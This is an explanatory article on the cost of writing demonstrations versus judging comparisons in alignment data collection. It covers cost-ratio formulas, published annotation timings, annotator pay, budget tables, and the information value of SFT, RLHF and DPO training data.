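# The cost of writing versus judging responses in alignment data collection

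## Demonstrations, comparisons and the work they ask of people

Alignment data are the examples and judgements that developers use to train a language model to respond as people want. A language model first learns to predict the next word of text, mostly from the internet, but this alone does not make it follow instructions or answer questions truthfully. Developers therefore train it further, using two main kinds of data from people, demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a response to a prompt, written by a person for the model to imitate. A comparison is a person's choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt, usually both written by a language model.

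Researchers commonly assume that comparisons cost less to collect than demonstrations, since reading two answers and picking one looks like less work than writing an answer. This assumption has influenced how developers spend their annotation budgets and which training methods they use. It is older than today's chatbots and began with a rather different problem.

### One prompt, two jobs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two OpenAI models' answers to the question of what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The models are GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which the paper introduced.

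An annotator writing a demonstration sees only the question. She works out what the user wants to know, determines what is true, decides how much to say and types an answer, such as "The pumpkin would burst. A cannonball is far heavier and harder than the shell, so it would go straight through." If she doesn't know the answer, she has to look it up.

An annotator comparing responses sees the question and two finished answers. In GPT-3's answer, the pumpkin is a strong magnet that pulls the cannonball in. InstructGPT's answer starts with the claim that no one can accurately predict the outcome, covers the ball's size, weight and density, and ends with a few possibilities, including the complete destruction of the pumpkin. The annotator picks the second answer, probably quickly.

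The labeller's choice carries much less information than the written answer. It records that the second response beats the first, but not that the second hedges absurdly. Ouyang and colleagues printed that response as an example of a mistake, and they suspect that the habit of hedging arose partly because they had instructed their labellers to reward "epistemic humility". Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on how developers train language models after the initial stage, that the chosen answer in a comparison is often just the better of those on offer, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. A demonstration, by contrast, gives the model an answer that somebody thought was good.

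Annotators who write responses and annotators who judge them both have to read the prompt and its source material first. This reading time is a few seconds for a short prompt. If the prompt asks for a summary of a forty-page contract, however, both have to read the contract, and judging can save time only on the work that follows.

A comparison can take more than a single click. In the interface that Ouyang and colleagues built, a contractor first scored each answer from 1 to 7, then answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it (did it follow the instruction, did it contain violent content, did it give harmful advice), and then ranked the answers. Writing a demonstration could also be fairly quick. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the average demonstration was 88 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the average prompt was 153. Writing is generally slower than judging,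 but the difference depends on the task and on how much else the developer asks the judge to do.

### What training does with the data

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains a model to reproduce demonstrations. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, a study of how to divide annotation money between the two kinds of data, write its loss (the quantity that training pushes down) as

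$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the demonstration an annotator wrote for it, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the collection of such pairs. The model is $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it produces $y$ given $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the model gives the demonstrations a higher probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so every word the annotator typed changes the model slightly. For example, "burst" becomes more likely after "The pumpkin would".

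Comparisons need other treatment, since the preferred answer may not deserve imitation. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that connects choices between pairs to hidden scores:

$$d = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2), \qquad P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ scores how well the response $y$ answers the prompt $x$, and $d$ is the first response's reward minus the second's. $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$, in which $e$ is the constant 2.718..., turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on $d$. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the better response a chance of about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. The formula allows for annotators who disagree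 or make mistakes, which it predicts will happen more often when two responses are close in quality.

Nobody can observe these rewards, so developers train a second network to estimate them. A reward model is a model trained on comparisons to score responses. Training adjusts its scores until the choices that the annotators really made come out as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

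$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one she rejected. Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. A penalty keeps it from drifting far from where it started, because the reward model's scores are trustworthy only for text like the text it learned from. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its economic attraction is that once the reward model exists, it can score any number of responses that no person will ever read.

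It also has a weak point. Training a reliable reward model is hard, and a bad one can do great damage to the result, which is the motive that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives for looking at a method without one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, supplied that method, DPO for short. They began from the reinforcement learning problem just described, penalty included, and rearranged its known solution so that the reward appears in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

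$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward quantity is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the language model directly:

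$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model produced by SFT. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of comparisons, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are again the chosen and rejected responses. $g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely a response is under the model in training than under the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. The two models are usually identical at the start, so $g$ is zero for both responses and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss then falls as the chosen response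 gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

The term "preference tuning" covers both training through a reward model and training directly on comparisons, as DPO does. Both methods can use the same comparisons, so annotators don't need to know which one the developer plans to use. DPO saves computing and engineering, but it doesn't make judgements cheaper to collect.

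Developers can pay for demonstrations before any useful model exists, but comparisons need a model that can already produce two answers worth comparing. Lambert reports that developers want those answers to come from the model in training or a closely related one, a restriction he does not apply to demonstrations. Comparisons can therefore become outdated as the model changes.

### Where the assumption came from

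In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, rather than working with language. A machine can learn such a task by imitation if a person can demonstrate it. People cannot easily demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and a nonhuman shape, but they can recognise the right movement when they see it.

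So the researchers asked people to recognise good behaviour rather than demonstrate it. Their system showed a person two clips of the machine's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picked the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to these choices, and trained the machine against that model while people continued to supply comparisons. With 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour to supply, a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

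This strong result supports a narrower claim than the one people later drew from it. Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons where demonstrations were hard or impossible to get. When they wrote that comparisons were easier for people, they meant easier than giving consistent numerical scores. They did not compare an hour of judging with an hour of demonstrating. They also noticed that raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in a short clip, and that for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. Comparing two one-second clips is about as little work as a judge could have, and comparing two long answers to a legal question takes much more.

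OpenAI applied the idea to general-purpose assistants in 2022 with InstructGPT, which it trained in three steps. Contractors first wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI used them to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked answers, mostly from the fine-tuned models, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to score higher on the reward model, on prompts for which nobody had to write or judge answers. Developers can repeat the second and third steps with new answers from the improved model.

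To speed up collection, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers implies $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36, from one reading of the prompt. These comparisons overlap a good deal. When the researchers shuffled them as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples too closely) in a single pass through the data, so they had to keep all the pairs from each prompt together. Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking presumably teach the model less than thirty-six from separate prompts, which makes the cost per comparison harder to interpret.

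About 40 contractors wrote and ranked responses. OpenAI screened candidates for both tasks by checking how often their rankings agreed with its researchers' and by grading answers they wrote to sensitive prompts.

The sequence of writing first and judging second predates OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues credit work from 2019 and 2020 on continuing texts in a given style and on summarisation. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes an earlier case, from 2018, in which researchers gave the learning system human demonstrations before it learned from preferences. InstructGPT made the sequence standard for language models. Raghavendra and colleagues describe it as usual for many leading systems, but also point to recent reasoning models that improved through reinforcement learning without SFT first.

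The claim that judging responses takes less effort than writing them spread along with the procedure. In their survey of earlier research, Rafailov and colleagues call relative judgements "often easier to collect than expert demonstrations", but they give no timings. Lambert says one of the field's core intuitions is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Raghavendra and colleagues say comparisons may be easier to obtain but potentially give less direct supervision. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that comparisons are necessarily the most efficient signal, and suggest that labellers might instead edit the model's answers or write criticisms of them.

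The intuition that judging is easier than making is surely right for the pumpkin, but it is less certain for the work that developers now give to people. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, many teams new to preference tuning use AI feedback, meaning comparisons made by a model, instead of human comparisons. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how the newest models divide the judging between people and machines. Human effort now goes largely into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do, where reliable judgements probably take longer.

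### Three questions for a budget

The cost ratio is the cost of one demonstration divided by the cost of one comparison for the same task. At a ratio of 5, one demonstration costs as much as five comparisons.

One contractor's choice may reflect a mistake or personal taste, but a second opinion costs money. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most of their comparisons, citing cost.

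Researchers also still need to find out when judging responses takes at least as much work as writing them. This may happen when the answers are long, the subject is difficult, or quick choices are too often wrong.

A team with $60,000 to spend on annotation can buy 2,000 hours of work, assuming an all-in rate of $30 an hour. It has to divide those hours between writing, judging and checking.

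## Measuring what one demonstration and one comparison cost

Most of the cost of annotation is people's time, so the cost ratio depends mainly on how long the two jobs take. A demonstration costs

$$C_D = w\,(t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{write}} + t_{\text{check}})$$

where $w$ is what the developer pays for an hour of work, and the three times are in hours. Checking includes any review by a colleague. A comparison costs

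$$C_C = w\left(\frac{t_{\text{read}}}{k} + t_{\text{judge}}\right) + g$$

Here $k$ is the number of comparisons an annotator makes per reading of the prompt. The judging time $t_{\text{judge}}$ covers reading the two responses and choosing between them. The last term, $g$, is the computing cost of generating the responses. It is usually tiny for short answers, but may be noticeable if an AI agent works for hours on each response.

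If the same people do both jobs for the same pay, and $g$ is small, the wage drops out of the cost ratio:

$$\frac{C_D}{C_C} \approx \frac{t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{write}} + t_{\text{check}}}{t_{\text{read}}/k + t_{\text{judge}}}$$

Reading time is in both the numerator and the denominator, so the longer it is, the closer the ratio comes to 1, unless annotators use each reading for several comparisons. The formulas leave out one-off costs, such as writing the instructions and building the interface.

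### Several comparisons from one reading

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. Their system summarised a book passage by passage, then repeatedly summarised the summaries until one was left. The same trained labellers, paid by the hour, wrote demonstrations and judged pairs of the model's summaries. For a passage of the original text, the researchers estimated that reading took 2.5 minutes, writing a demonstration took 4 minutes and judging a comparison took 1.5 minutes.

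A demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and a lone comparison took 4, so the demonstration took only about 1.6 times as long. Judging was much quicker than writing, but reading the passage took up more than half of the comparison time.

Judging two summaries of a whole book takes almost as long as writing one, because the labeller has to read the book first. Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it. Suppose that judging two summaries takes 15 minutes (an invented figure). A demonstration then takes about 13 hours, and reading the book to make a single comparison takes about 12 and a quarter, so a demonstration takes 1.06 times as long. Splitting the book into passages was partly a way to avoid this problem.

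The other way to reduce reading time per comparison is to collect several comparisons from each reading. Wu and colleagues typically showed a labeller three summaries of the same passage and asked for all three pairwise choices. This cuts the reading time per comparison from 2.5 minutes to about 0.8, so the whole comparison should take 2.3 minutes, but in practice it took 1.8. The table below compares these figures with the formula's results for other numbers of comparisons, assuming each judgement always takes 1.5 minutes.

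| Comparisons per reading | Minutes per comparison | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 (measured) | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| No limit | 1.5 | 4.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the first two extra comparisons. The pattern was similar on longer tasks further up the tree of summaries, where a demonstration generally took 10 to 15 minutes, as did a set of three comparisons.

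Labellers took less time than the formula predicted, probably because the three comparisons overlapped. They had only three summaries to read, whereas three separate pairs would contain six. The last choice also sometimes follows from the others, since a labeller who prefers A to B and B to C doesn't need to think about A and C.

Three comparisons among the same three summaries carry slightly less information than three unrelated comparisons. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three unrelated comparisons have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes, which is 3 bits. When the comparisons are among summaries A, B and C, two of those eight outcomes are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse), and a consistent labeller never gives them. The other six outcomes match the six ways of ranking three summaries, so the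 comparisons carry at most $\log_2(6)$, or 2.58 bits. They carry that much only if all six rankings are equally likely and the labeller makes no mistakes.

The loss is small compared with the time saved. Three comparisons at 1.8 minutes each take 5.4 minutes and yield up to 2.58 bits, or about 2.1 minutes per bit. A lone comparison takes 4 minutes and yields at most one bit. These figures don't account for the correlation between the three comparisons, which all concern the same passage. Wu and colleagues accepted this drawback. The same kind of correlation later made InstructGPT's reward model overfit.

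In principle, a writer could also produce several demonstrations from one reading. Wu and colleagues briefly asked labellers to write several summaries of one passage at different lengths, but stopped because the summaries were so similar. Contractors also found it difficult to write several distinct summaries of the same book. A model can produce different responses more easily, which is why only the formula for comparisons includes $k$.

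Their 6.5 minutes doesn't include time for review, although a second labeller often gave detailed feedback on the work. If the reviewer spends 2.5 minutes reading the passage and one minute commenting, a demonstration takes 10 minutes in total, and the calculated ratio at three comparisons per reading rises from 2.8 to 4.3. This assumes that nobody reviews the comparisons, which would be a questionable way to save time.

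### Timings on shorter texts

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) timed annotators working on Reddit posts. For each post, an annotator chose the better of two model summaries, wrote a critique of another model summary and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. On average, the comparison took 61.5 seconds, the critique 182.5 and the ideal summary 195.5. Writing the summary therefore took about 3.2 times as long as making the comparison.

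The same annotator did all three jobs for a given post, and probably read it carefully only once. The ratio depends on which job's recorded time included that reading. Suppose the reading took 30 seconds. If it was timed as part of the comparison, someone who only wrote summaries would need 225.5 seconds for each, and the ratio would be 3.7. If it was timed as part of the writing, someone who only made comparisons would need 91.5 seconds for each, and the ratio would be 2.1. The annotators may also have written faster because they had just seen three attempts at the same summary.

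The researchers ignored timings under 20 seconds or over 420. The upper limit excludes people who took a break, but also anyone who worked for eight minutes on a difficult summary. Long sessions are presumably more common in writing than in judging, so the average writing time is probably too short. The lower limit excludes very quick choices, which makes the average comparison look slower. Both limits would make the ratio of writing time to judging time too low.

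Random variation is a smaller worry. The standard errors are 5.3 seconds for the comparison and 6.1 seconds for the summary, so the ratio has a standard error of about 0.3 if the two estimates are independent.

Finding the main fault in a summary and writing a critique of it took only 13 seconds less than writing a good summary. That gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, and the average critique was half as long as the average summary (20 tokens against 41). A developer who asks judges to explain themselves should therefore expect to pay more than for a comparison alone.

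*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found similar times more recently. It had 32 professional annotators compare pairs of replies to short conversations, to test whether a model could predict each person's choices. Choosing the more helpful reply took a mean of 57.4 seconds (median 47), and choosing the more harmless one took a mean of 56.2 seconds (median 48). The annotators then watched a replay of their own session and explained their reasoning aloud, which took about five times as long as the judgement.

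These comparisons took almost the same time as those on Reddit posts, but this is partly a coincidence. He and colleagues counted the whole session except idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, some of which may have been silent reading. The replies they used came from a 2022 dataset, and models now often write longer answers, which would take longer to compare. The study gives no cost ratio because nobody in it wrote demonstrations.

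Ignoring neutral judgements is another way to underestimate the time a usable comparison takes. The annotators could choose "neutral", and did so in 31.1% of the judgements about helpfulness and 43.9% of those about harmlessness. The standard losses for preference tuning need a winner and a loser. If a developer discards the neutral judgements, each usable preference takes about 83 seconds for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. Forcing annotators to choose avoids discarding judgements, but some of the forced choices will be nearly random.

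Nobody appears to have published a similar pair of timings for the expert work that laboratories now buy. One worker's account suggests that writing now takes far longer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article on people who train AI to do their own jobs, follows a former journalist hired by Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers. On her project, people wrote a question that a user might ask, an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. The list can also help to grade other answers, so the task isn't quite a demonstration in the sense used here, but the writing times from 2021 and 2023 are clearly no guide to how long this work takes.

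### What 2,000 hours buy

At the assumed $30 an hour, the team's $60,000 buys 2,000 hours of work. At the speeds Scheurer and colleagues measured, the money could buy about 36,800 demonstrations at $1.63 each or 117,000 comparisons at 51 cents each, so a demonstration costs 3.2 times as much as a comparison. These totals assume that the team spends nothing on checking and that every paid hour goes into the work. The same money buys much less with the passages from novels.

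| Timings used | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues, Reddit posts | 36,800 | 117,000 | 3.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, one comparison per reading | 18,500 | 30,000 | 1.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, three per reading (measured) | 18,500 | 66,700 | 3.6 |

Each row gives two alternative uses of the same hours. The team gets more than twice as many comparisons when it collects three per reading instead of one, even though the wage, the task and the people stay the same.

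### Pay and price

Current pay varies widely. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for an AI trainer in the United States at $31 an hour in early 2026. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article from September 2026 on what doctors and lawyers earn from this work, has the best breakdown by kind of work. It reports $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed experts in medicine, law and finance. Much of the article's information also comes from Mercor, which has an interest in making the work look attractive. According to Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing*, the recruitment company HireArt puts pay for entry-level generalists in the United States at only $12.50 to $15.50 an hour.

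Reported average pay for experts varies a good deal by source and date. Mercor's website lists an average contracted rate of $90 an hour, while Dagens PS found $111 on the company's page for experts and reports that Mercor's chief executive had said about $125.

Advertised rates vary even more between companies. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects job advertisements, compared platforms on 4 December 2026 for roles open to people in the United States. In law, medicine and finance, the median rate was $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Some of the difference is probably because platforms use the same label for different work, and workers don't necessarily receive the advertised rate.

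The developer pays more than these figures, because a vendor that recruits and manages the annotators adds its own costs and profit. Sacra, which analyses private companies, reports that payments to contractors make up 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that ratio, a worker who earns $31 an hour costs the customer between $44 and $52, and a customer who pays $30 an hour gets a worker who earns $18 to $21, which is within the range for simple tasks. The running example is therefore plausible for generalists who summarise Reddit posts, but not for doctors.

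Scheurer and colleagues' spending gives a rough check on the hourly rate. They spent $40,000 on collecting their dataset and on human evaluations. At the average speeds, doing all three jobs for the dataset's roughly 6,400 posts takes around 780 hours. That comes to about $51 an hour, but the true rate for annotation was lower because some of the money went to the evaluations. At $50 an hour, the $60,000 budget would buy 1,200 hours instead of 2,000, enough for 22,100 demonstrations or 70,200 comparisons. The cost ratio would still be 3.2.

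The wage does affect the ratio when the writers and the judges are different people. The next table uses the same timings for Reddit posts, with wages of $20 an hour for a generalist and $100 an hour for an expert.

| Writer | Judge | One demonstration | One comparison | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Generalist | $1.09 | $0.34 | 3.2 |
| Expert | Generalist | $5.43 | $0.34 | 16 |
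| Generalist | Expert | $1.09 | $1.71 | 0.6 |
| Expert | Expert | $5.43 | $1.71 | 3.2 |

A lawyer may have to write an accurate explanation of a tenancy agreement, but almost anyone can tell which of two accurate explanations is clearer. In that case, one demonstration costs as much as 16 comparisons. At a clinic, a comparison can cost more than a demonstration, because a generalist can write a reply to a patient from an approved leaflet, but it may take a doctor to decide which of two freely written replies is safer. With these timings, a demonstration and a comparison cost the same when the judge earns 3.2 times as much as the writer.

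Vendor margins don't change these ratios if the margin is the same percentage for both groups. The assumption that experts and generalists work at the same speed is more doubtful. Hiring a lower-paid judge also saves nothing if she can't tell which answer is right.

### Running a timing pilot

The ratio ranged from 1.6 to 3.6 within a single project, so a team should measure its own before committing a budget. In a useful pilot, the same people write demonstrations and compare responses for the same prompts.

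Ten annotators and 40 prompts from the real project would be enough to start. Five annotators write responses to 20 of the prompts and judge pairs for the other 20, and the other five do the reverse. Every annotator then does both jobs and every prompt is used for both, but nobody writes and judges on the same prompt, which avoids the uncertainty about reading time in Scheurer and colleagues' figures. About half of each group should write first and the rest should judge first, so that practice and tiredness affect the two jobs about equally. A few uncounted training items beforehand also help. He and colleagues used ten.

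The software should show the prompt alone, then reveal the responses or the writing box when the annotator clicks to continue. This records reading time separately, so the team can use the formulas to estimate the effect of sharing it across comparisons. If the team plans to collect three comparisons per reading, it should also time that arrangement, because annotators may be faster than the formula predicts, as they were with the novels.

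Annotators in the pilot need to be paid for all the time they spend on tasks. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a freelance communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and tasks that ran over went unpaid. Billing records from a project like that would understate how long the work takes, probably by more for writing than for judging.

For each job the team should report the median time and the spread, for example the range of the middle half of the timings. A few very long sessions barely move the median, so the team doesn't need to discard them. The budget should use the mean, because the team pays for all the hours, including those in slow sessions. In He and colleagues' data the median judgement was 15% to 18% shorter than the mean, so a budget based on the median would have fallen short by about that much. The team should also calculate the ratio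 separately for each annotator, since some people write fluently but take a long time to choose.

Finally, the team should count only usable items. If reviewers reject one demonstration in ten, the cost of a usable one rises from $1.63 to $1.81. Neutral judgements raise the cost of a usable comparison in the same way.

At the speeds for Reddit posts, 200 demonstrations and 200 comparisons take about 14 hours and cost around $430, which is 0.7% of the $60,000. If the timings vary as much as Scheurer and colleagues' did, a measured ratio of 3.2 would have a margin of error of about 0.6 either way, or somewhat more if the annotators differ a lot from one another.

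## What an hour of writing and an hour of judging teach a model

At the speeds for Reddit posts, one demonstration costs as much as 3.2 comparisons. Buying comparisons is better only if 3.2 of them improve the model more than one demonstration would. To choose between them, a team therefore needs to know how much an hour of each kind of work improves the model, as well as the price per item.

### Gain per dollar

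Let $Q$ be the quality of the trained model, for example the share of its summaries that readers prefer to a fixed set of alternatives. Let $n_D$ and $n_C$ be the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, and $C_D$ and $C_C$ the cost of one of each, as before. The best division of a budget usually satisfies

$$\frac{1}{C_D}\frac{\partial Q}{\partial n_D}=\frac{1}{C_C}\frac{\partial Q}{\partial n_C}$$

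The derivative $\partial Q/\partial n_D$ is the improvement from one more demonstration when the number of comparisons stays the same. Dividing it by the cost of a demonstration gives the improvement per extra dollar. If demonstrations and comparisons differ in improvement per dollar, the team should move money to the kind with the higher gain. That gain normally falls as the team buys more of that kind, so the two gains converge. If they never become equal, all the money should go to that kind.

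Suppose 100 more demonstrations, costing $163 in total, would raise $Q$ by one percentage point, and 100 more comparisons, costing $51 in total, would raise it by half a point (both gains are invented). Demonstrations then add about 0.6 points per $100 and comparisons about 1.0, so the next dollar is better spent on comparisons, even though each one raises $Q$ half as much as a demonstration.

The gains from writing and judging also depend on each other. A model learns little from a choice between two incoherent summaries, so comparisons are worth more after it has trained on some demonstrations. The rule can also mislead when the amount of data is very small, because fifty comparisons may be too few to train a usable reward model even where five thousand would be well worth the money.

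### The same labellers on both jobs

Wu and colleagues measured these gains in their work on novels. They used the lowest level of the task, in which a model summarises a passage of about 600 tokens in at most 128 tokens. The model was one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, with 6 billion parameters.

The researchers trained three versions by SFT, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then had labellers compare summaries written by the first two versions, collecting about as many comparisons for each version as it had demonstrations. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, then ran a single round of reinforcement learning. As in the rest of the project, the same people wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. An earlier OpenAI study had also found large gains from comparisons, but its demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written for their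 own posts, often badly, so it could not show whether good demonstrations would have done as well.

The model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons performed about as well as the one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. The model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat the one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. The next table gives the data in hours, at 6.5 minutes per demonstration and the measured 1.8 minutes per comparison.

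| Data | Hours of work | Cost at $30 an hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 | $32,500 | About equal to the next row |
| 5,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | 692 | $20,750 | About equal to the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 | $65,000 | Worse than the next row |
| 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 | $41,500 | Clearly better than the row above |

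In both cases the mixed data took 36% less labour. The team with $60,000 could afford the best of these four datasets and have over 600 hours of labour left, but it could not quite afford the 20,000 demonstrations that produced a worse model. If the labellers had reread the passage for every comparison, at 4 minutes each, the saving would have been 19%.

Judging has a larger advantage when a team is adding to data it already has. A team with 5,000 demonstrations can collect 5,000 more in 542 hours, or 5,000 comparisons in 150 hours, and get about the same improvement. Because the items were about equally useful, an hour of judging improved the model about 3.6 times as much as an hour of writing, which is the ratio of collection times. At 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons were also more useful per item, and 300 hours of judging improved the model more than 1,083 hours of writing.

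These are averages over thousands of items, so they don't give the value of one more comparison. The researchers also didn't compare equal hours of writing and judging. The 542 hours would have been enough for about 18,000 comparisons, but nobody knows how good a model trained on those would have been.

The experiment covers one task, one size of model and one round of reinforcement learning. Developers usually repeat the round with fresh comparisons, which might widen or narrow the advantage of comparisons. The hours exclude computing and engineers' time, and reinforcement learning needs more of both than SFT does. Every model began with at least 5,000 demonstrations, so the experiment did not test comparisons alone. Wu and colleagues limit their claim to models above a certain quality. A current model would probably reach that quality on this task with few or no demonstrations. If so, the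 advantage of comparisons would begin much earlier.

### One bit against two thousand

Wu and colleagues found that 5,000 comparisons taught their model about as much as 5,000 demonstrations. They point out that this is odd, because a comparison yields less than one bit of information and a demonstration potentially thousands. GPT-3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so one token can carry up to 15.6 bits and a 128-token summary up to about 2,000. The comparisons came mostly in sets of three, and each set carries at most 2.58 bits, or 0.86 per comparison. Five thousand comparisons therefore hold at most 4,300 bits, little more than two full-length demonstrations can hold.

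The figure of 2,000 bits is too high because it treats every word as completely unpredictable, when a language model can already predict much of a summary. If each token carried only 2 bits of new information (an illustrative figure), a 100-token summary would carry 200 bits, and all the comparisons together would equal about 21 demonstrations, which is still oddly few.

The figure for comparisons is also too high. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, makes the point that a label can be as unpredictable as a coin toss and say nothing about which response is better. Suppose a developer considers two responses equally likely to be the better one, and an annotator picks the better one with probability $p$. Her choice then carries

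$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is only 0.16 bits when the better response leads by one point, and 0.72 bits when it leads by three.

In Xing's model, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better is proportional to $1/(\beta^2\delta^2)$, where $\delta$ is the true difference in reward and $\beta$ is how strongly the annotator's attention ties her choice to that difference. Halving her attention therefore quadruples the number of labels needed. If working twice as fast halves annotators' attention, an hour of judging gives half as much information, even though it produces twice as many labels.

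A team can get more information from each label by choosing pairs of responses that differ more. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse a common way to do this, in which a model writes $N$ responses and the best is paired with another. A larger $N$ widens the difference within pairs but leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses. They recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the bottleneck. Their analysis assumes the best response has already been identified. If a person has to read eight responses to find it, much of the advantage per hour disappears.

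All of this makes comparisons seem to contain even less information, so their success must come from what that information is about and how training uses it.

### What the information is about

Wu and colleagues' labellers compared summaries that the model had written. If the model often confuses two characters, in some pairs only one summary will contain the mistake, and the labellers will tend to choose the other. A demonstration shows a correct summary of one passage, but it doesn't show which mistakes the model often makes.

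In a parallel case from robotics, *HOIST* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned to place suspended loads from 50 human demonstrations. In simulation, its position error fell from 22.4 cm to 18.6 cm with 30 more demonstrations, and to 6.3 cm with 30 practice attempts and a reward for accurate placement. On the real robot, the error fell from 9.3 cm to 8.6 cm with more demonstrations and 6.4 cm with practice, but the error in the load's angle roughly doubled with either method. Practice corrected mistakes that remained after imitation, and it reduced position error more than the same number of extra demonstrations. The reward was based on measured position, however, so the experiment doesn't show that training on human choices would have worked as well.

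Many details of a demonstration also have no bearing on its quality. Two good summaries of a passage can differ in almost every word, and SFT trains the model to reproduce whichever one the labeller wrote. Wu and colleagues assigned their writers a range of target lengths but told the people who judged summaries to allow for length. Each demonstration therefore trained the model partly to match the length its writer had been assigned.

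Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) put this into mathematical form in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. If a question has ten correct answers and a writer picks at random from the ones she likes, there are $2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023$ possible sets of favourites. With two such questions there are over a million combinations, and a method that tries to match the writer has to find the right one. The correct answers are the same whichever ones she favours, so a model that only has to answer correctly has far less to learn. Joshi and colleagues prove that training for likelihood, as SFT does, can fail in simple cases of this kind.

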